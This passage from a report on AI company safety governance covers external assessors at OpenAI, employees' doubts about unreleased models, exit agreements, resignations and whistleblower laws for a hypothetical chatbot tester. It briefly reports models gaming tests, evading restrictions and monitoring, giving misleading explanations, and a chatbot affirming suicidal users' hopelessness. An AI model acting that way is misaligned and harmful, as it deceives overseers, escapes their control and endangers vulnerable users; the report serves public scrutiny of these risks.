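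These terms are better than a company's unsupported word, but Altman had promised assessors "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's Slack. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That would discourage someone like the two who wrote the emails. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

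| What OpenAI reports | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| It withheld GPT-6.1 Astra | Anyone can see that the model never came out, but its scores are not public |
| GPT-6.2 Astra matches GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests | Researchers can test the released models, though not under OpenAI's internal conditions |
| Models in training have no live internet access | The assessors may be able to inspect this, but the public can't |
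| A safety review precedes each stage | Very little, unless OpenAI or the assessors publish the results |
| The SAG and the SSC may examine its decisions | Only the conclusions that OpenAI chooses to publish |

California sued OpenAI in November over what Attorney General Rob Bonta called 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". He also alleged that the company's culture puts growth and speed ahead of safety. If the case goes forward, it may reveal more, because his lawyers could ask for the two employees' emails and the replies.

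### Staff doubts about unreleased models

On 24 November Axios, citing more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions, reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic doubted whether the companies could safely release their most advanced internal models. Some thought the problems were fixable, and others wanted to stop training new models, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*.

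The main technical worries among AI staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were reportedly that a more capable model may learn to game its tests or get around its restrictions during reinforcement learning, and that advanced models increasingly hide their reasoning or give misleading explanations that satisfy the people checking them. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* reported that one researcher told Axios that if companies keep making models smarter, the models "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

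Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story, but they can't show how common these doubts are at either company. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released a week before the Axios report, give the second worry some support because the model could sometimes evade monitoring better than its predecessor.

An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the first phase of training for a recent model to strengthen security. In the quoted replies, neither company disputes what the employees described. Some of the employees also feared that executives would put profit before safety, and IBTimes UK found no response from executives to this concern in the report.

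The staff had also debated whether to keep future models for internal use only, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the Hugging Face breach supports this. Withholding a model protects its would-be users but protects everyone else less if the company keeps using it.

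### Do the stricter reviews cover user harm?

OpenAI tests new models for some kinds of user harm. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on answers to users under 18 and on simulated conversations about mental health. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update on two other models, lists a test called MentalHealthBench. But these tests may only track how the models behave.

The reviews OpenAI described in November mainly test for dangerous capabilities and disobedience, and the outside assessors' first assignments cover alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. A chatbot with an affectionate voice could still make a lonely person depend on it, even if it stayed within its permissions, reported its actions truthfully and never tried to reach the internet.

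The three stages also suit agents better than companions. Employees who give a coding agent real work may well notice when it exceeds its instructions, but they are unlikely to notice that a companion's voice makes isolated teenagers withdraw from their friends, since few employees belong to that group.

OpenAI handled ChatGPT for Teens differently from GPT-6.1 Astra. On 8 October, ten days after OpenAI shelved Astra, Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk, according to Bonifacic (2026) in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*. There is no public sign that OpenAI suspended the product while it looked into the findings.

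OpenAI could use the same method for user harm. Before changing ChatGPT's personality, it could write a safety case arguing that regular users will see other people as often as before. Its 2025 trial with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology already measured how often participants socialized, but the company would have to run a longer trial and decide beforehand what result would stop the launch.

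## Taking a warning outside the company: whistleblowers, resignations and the law

If managers launch a product despite an employee's warning, the employee can still go to a regulator, as Shane Jones did at Microsoft, or resign and speak publicly. Until May 2024, anyone who resigned from OpenAI and then criticised it risked losing much of what they had earned there.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

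OpenAI gave departing staff an agreement that forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives or to mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign could lose their *vested equity*, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, putting nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

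After Vox reported the terms on 17 May 2024, Altman said that he was embarrassed and hadn't known about them, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then published company documents from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad power over former employees' equity. He may have signed without reading the clauses, but it was his job to know what he was signing. Within days OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former staff from them. The threat had probably already worked, since people who had signed couldn't explain their silence.

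Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, had resigned the same week. He wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power for its research. Leike was mainly worried about controlling future systems. His complaint about priorities also fits how OpenAI handled user harm, but he didn't warn that any particular product would hurt people.

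In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to do four things:

- stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks
- let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- allow open criticism that protects trade secrets
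- not punish people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

The fourth request is the most contentious. A company can hardly let each employee decide when the internal process has failed, because some will decide too soon and publish things that help rivals or attackers. But without this protection, a company can ignore a warning indefinitely and still sue the person who publishes it. The signatories noted that ordinary whistleblower laws cover illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried them weren't illegal.

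In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about OpenAI's employee agreements. They alleged that the agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up any reward for doing so. An SEC rule forbids impeding anyone from reporting a possible securities violation, and the commission has enforced it against private companies as well as listed ones. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. The SEC is not known to have taken public action on the complaint.

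### What people alleged when they resigned

Staff who resigned later have seldom warned about a particular product. Steven Adler came close in October 2025, about a year after leaving OpenAI. He wrote in the New York Times that before allowing erotica, the company should publish evidence for its claim to have mitigated users' mental health problems.

In February 2026, researchers working on safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly quit within days of each other, as Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up*. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but he didn't describe a particular decision. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned over the company's plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. People had told ChatGPT about their illnesses and relationships, and she feared that advertising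 based on what they had shared could manipulate them. OpenAI said that advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers and that it would keep conversations private from advertisers.

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on *pre-training*, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, according to LADbible's *OpenAI safety expert quits* (2026). He accused both of racing towards systems that could escape human control. Evan Hubinger, a scientist still at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*. Anthropic replied that it would keep testing its models aggressively for dangerous capabilities and wanted to work with the industry on the pace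 of releases.

David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI is harder for the company to dismiss. He led the writing of its safety reports for 12 frontier releases and helped draft the Preparedness Framework, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*. In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026, he argued that releasing systems, finding faults and then adding safeguards makes periodic failures inevitable, and that the failures grow as models become more capable. He cited the Hugging Face breach and other cases of agents misbehaving. He wanted AI companies to operate more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slower planning. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes him blaming a culture of "unimpeded optimism".

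OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It had held back GPT-6.1 Astra five days before the essay appeared. But Robinson's complaint was that the company kept discovering problems late, and withholding one model doesn't refute that. He also disclosed that he had hired a public relations firm, which shows he wanted attention but isn't evidence that he was wrong.

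Many of these allegations are about general haste and carelessness, perhaps because former staff still owe the company confidentiality and often can't publish the details that would make a warning useful. Some may also have had no specific dangerous decision to report. Outsiders can't tell which explanation applies to whom.

Staff who handle documents carelessly also risk dismissal. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, and the company said they had violated its policies on sensitive information. The press accounts do not make clear whether any of the three was trying to report a danger.

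### The companies' own channels

In 2024, OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns. Staff can go to a manager, the human resources or legal department, or an integrity hotline that accepts anonymous reports. The company promises not to retaliate against people who report in good faith and recognises their right to go to a government agency.

Anthropic's October 2024 scaling policy let staff report breaches of the policy anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to the board if the report concerned that officer. In the policy, the company also promised to protect staff from retaliation and ruled out non-disparagement terms that would discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns. In July 2024, a co-founder had acknowledged that some of Anthropic's severance agreements contained such terms, and said that anyone who had signed one was free to raise safety concerns.

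Microsoft's framework for frontier models refers staff to the company's ordinary channels for reporting misconduct, which offer anonymity and protection from retaliation. Google and Meta also have general codes of conduct and hotlines. xAI's August 2025 framework stated that employees had whistleblower protection when they told government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. That wording would leave out harm that builds up over months.

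These channels, like OpenAI's route for reporting breaches of its Preparedness Framework, suit someone who can point to a broken rule, which a tester worried about dependence usually can't do. Anonymity also gives a tester little protection when only four people ran the test.

### Whom the law protects

| Law | Whom it covers | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees of frontier developers who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act's transparency rules | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another such employee who can investigate |
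| California's general whistleblower law | All employees, but not contractors | A suspected breach of any law | A government agency, a manager or a colleague who can investigate |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | Nobody | Nothing | Nobody |
| New York's general whistleblower law | Current and former employees and many individual contractors | A suspected breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor or a public body |
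| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, contractors, job applicants and others who learn of a breach through work | Breaches of listed areas of EU law, including consumer protection, product safety and, since August 2026, the AI Act | The employer or an authority, and the public in limited circumstances |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, not yet passed | Current and former employees and contractors | Security lapses, breaches of federal law, or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress or management |

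The table includes New York's RAISE Act because older descriptions of its whistleblower protections are out of date. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 had a section protecting employees and contractors who reported safety concerns. Lawmakers removed that section in March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

SB 53 also requires the largest developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and a summary to its officers and directors at least every quarter. An officer or director accused in a report doesn't receive the summary, as Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* explains.

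California's SB 53 sets weak penalties for retaliation. The state's labour commissioner can fine a company up to $10,000, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, while the act defines a large developer as one with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, or about $10,000 every ten minutes. A lawsuit by the employee is a bigger deterrent. Once an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. This burden of proof matters in disputes like Ryan Beiermeister's.

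The European Commission's AI Office, which oversees the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can submit reports and answer the office's questions anonymously, in any official EU language. Reports are confidential, but protection from retaliation comes from the EU's whistleblower directive.

### A report about suicidal users

Suppose a tester in California believes that her company's companion chatbot will make suicidal users feel worse. In long role-plays, the chatbot kept agreeing that nothing would improve. Her managers have seen the transcripts and decided to launch it.

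SB 53 almost certainly doesn't protect her report of that danger. The law applies only to companies that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so a company that builds companions on someone else's model may fall outside it. Her job might not make her a "covered" employee either. The main obstacle is the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which, much like the one in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, counts deaths only if a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, so suicides in separate homes don't qualify.

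The incident must also involve weapons of mass destruction, a model escaping control, or an unsupervised model carrying out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The list doesn't include deliberately encouraging someone to kill themselves, which is a felony in California.

California's general whistleblower law is more useful to the tester because of SB 243, the state's companion chatbot law, in force since January 2026. Under SB 243, an operator may not offer a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing it from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users at risk to a crisis service. If the tester has reasonable cause to believe that the company has no working protocol, the company may not punish her for reporting this suspected breach of law to her manager or the attorney general.

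Her position is weaker if the protocol works as written. A chatbot could show the crisis line whenever someone mentions suicide, then go back to agreeing that life is hopeless. She would need to identify another breach, perhaps of consumer law, which forbids unfair or deceptive practices. An advertisement calling the companion safe for vulnerable people would help her case. Her protection therefore depends on whether she or a lawyer can frame her concern about users as a claim that the company broke a statute.

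If she worked in New York, the state's general whistleblower law would protect her better, because it covers reports of a danger to public health even when nobody has broken a law. The Institute for Law & AI notes that this includes significant harm to a single person. She would normally have to try to tell her employer before going to a public body, but she has already done that. The removal of the RAISE Act's whistleblower section therefore matters less for user harm than it seems to.

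In the EU, she could argue that the chatbot breaches the AI Act's ban on systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, such as age or disability, and distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. She would need only reasonable grounds to believe this. But the directive mainly helps people who work in Europe, for example at OpenAI's Irish company, and would do little for a tester in San Francisco.

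The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a US Senate bill, would probably protect her wherever in the United States she worked. It covers a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public health, with no minimum number of victims. An employee who won her case would be entitled to reinstatement and double back pay, and companies could not force such cases into private arbitration.

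Two phrases in the bill could leave whistleblowers unprotected. It excludes common commercial products "within which artificial intelligence is embedded", such as word processors. A standalone companion is itself an AI system, but a company might argue that a companion inside a photo-sharing app is excluded. The danger must also be "specific". Courts applying the same words to federal employees have considered how likely, how imminent and how serious the harm is. A tester would probably not meet that standard by saying the chatbot feels wrong, but would have a good chance with 40 transcripts and a failure rate.

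The bill's prospects are uncertain. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill in June 2026. In late September he tried to pass it without a recorded vote, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), and it was still pending on 5 November. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. A separate House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would put what California's, New York's and Illinois's frontier safety laws cover under federal law, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). That could affect SB 53, though the FRONTIER Act's original draft left state consumer protection laws in place.

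Securities law helps the tester only if the company has misled investors, for example by telling them that its AI companion passed tests it had failed. She could then report the company to the SEC and receive 10 to 30% of the money collected if the penalties exceeded $1 million. She must report to the SEC itself to get the strongest protection. Another law protects employees who internally report fraud against shareholders, but it mainly covers listed companies such as Meta and Microsoft.

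Federal labour law adds little protection for employees who warn about harm to users. It covers employees who act together over pay and working conditions, so such a warning usually falls outside it unless it is tied to the staff's own treatment. It also excludes supervisors, who are often the people senior enough to see a launch decision.

The main American laws discussed here protect reports to managers or public authorities, but generally not essays or interviews. Federal law also lets people disclose trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law, but not to a journalist. An employee who wants both legal protection and public attention should therefore go to the authorities first.

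### Disclosure without a whistleblower

The public learned of many of the warnings in this report through lawsuits rather than leaks. In a lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath, a process called *discovery*. Discovery produced Murati's testimony about the safety board and, in New Mexico's case, the messages of Meta's child safety staff.

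Discovery in a lawsuit can reach memos that employees would not dare to publish, but it comes late. Someone usually has to suffer harm, find a lawyer and defeat the company's attempts to have the case dismissed. Even then, a judge may keep documents secret, communications with lawyers are usually privileged, and a settlement can end the process before the public sees anything.

Regulators can act earlier, as the Federal Trade Commission did in September 2025 when it ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about companion chatbots. It asked how they approve characters, make money from engagement, and test for harm before and after release. Together, the answers about engagement and testing could show whether a company knew that its most profitable users were also the ones doing worst.

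The commission used a power that lets it study an industry without first accusing anyone of breaking the law. Companies must answer, but the public may wait years for the findings. The commission sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. In September 2026 an official confirmed a separate investigation of several AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. An investigation can lead to a lawsuit or a binding settlement, but the commission normally keeps the evidence confidential while investigating.

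State attorneys general can also demand documents before they sue, as 42 did when they subpoenaed OpenAI over sycophancy. They are useful in cases of user harm because consumer law doesn't require the harm to be catastrophic. Congress may soon make its own demands. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and plan to investigate several matters, including AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

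Even without an investigation, California's SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to publish their suicide protocols and, from July 2027, to report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to crisis services. People harmed by a breach can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The referral count leaves out users whom the chatbot missed, and a rise could mean better detection or more people in distress. The law doesn't require an operator to disclose that its own testers opposed a launch.

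### Does discovery stop staff from writing warnings down?

Because a written warning can help a harmed user's family win in court, company lawyers have a reason to tell staff to raise concerns by phone, copy a lawyer on every message, or stop collecting data that would show a problem. If staff follow this advice, executives receive vaguer warnings and users are less safe.

Evidence about Google and allegations against Meta make this worry realistic. In antitrust cases, judges criticised Google for failing to preserve employees' chats, and evidence showed that it had taught staff to be careful about what they wrote. In September 2025, current and former Meta employees told Congress that company lawyers had edited or blocked research into virtual reality's risks to children. Meta denied suppressing research and said the employees' examples had been chosen to support a false story.

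A lack of written warnings is no defence to a claim that the company should have known about a danger. Once a company expects a lawsuit, it must preserve relevant records, and a court can punish it for destroying them. A clear warning with no reply is the most damaging document, but a warning can help the company if later records show that someone tested the product and fixed the fault. Federal courts generally don't allow a later fix as proof of negligence, so the company has less reason to fear making one.

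Since 2005, American hospitals have been able to report errors to patient safety organisations under a federal privilege that keeps most of those reports out of court. A family that sues can still get the patient's medical records. A similar privilege for AI companies could be a partial remedy. It would protect reports of near misses sent to an independent body, while leaving test results, launch approvals and ordinary messages open to discovery.

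A broader privilege would be a mistake. It could have hidden the messages Meta's child safety staff sent, and the public has few other ways to learn that a company released a product against its own employees' advice. The narrow version would still protect a tester who wanted to report the chatbot's hopeless answers before anyone was hurt, as long as the body receiving her report could require the company to respond.
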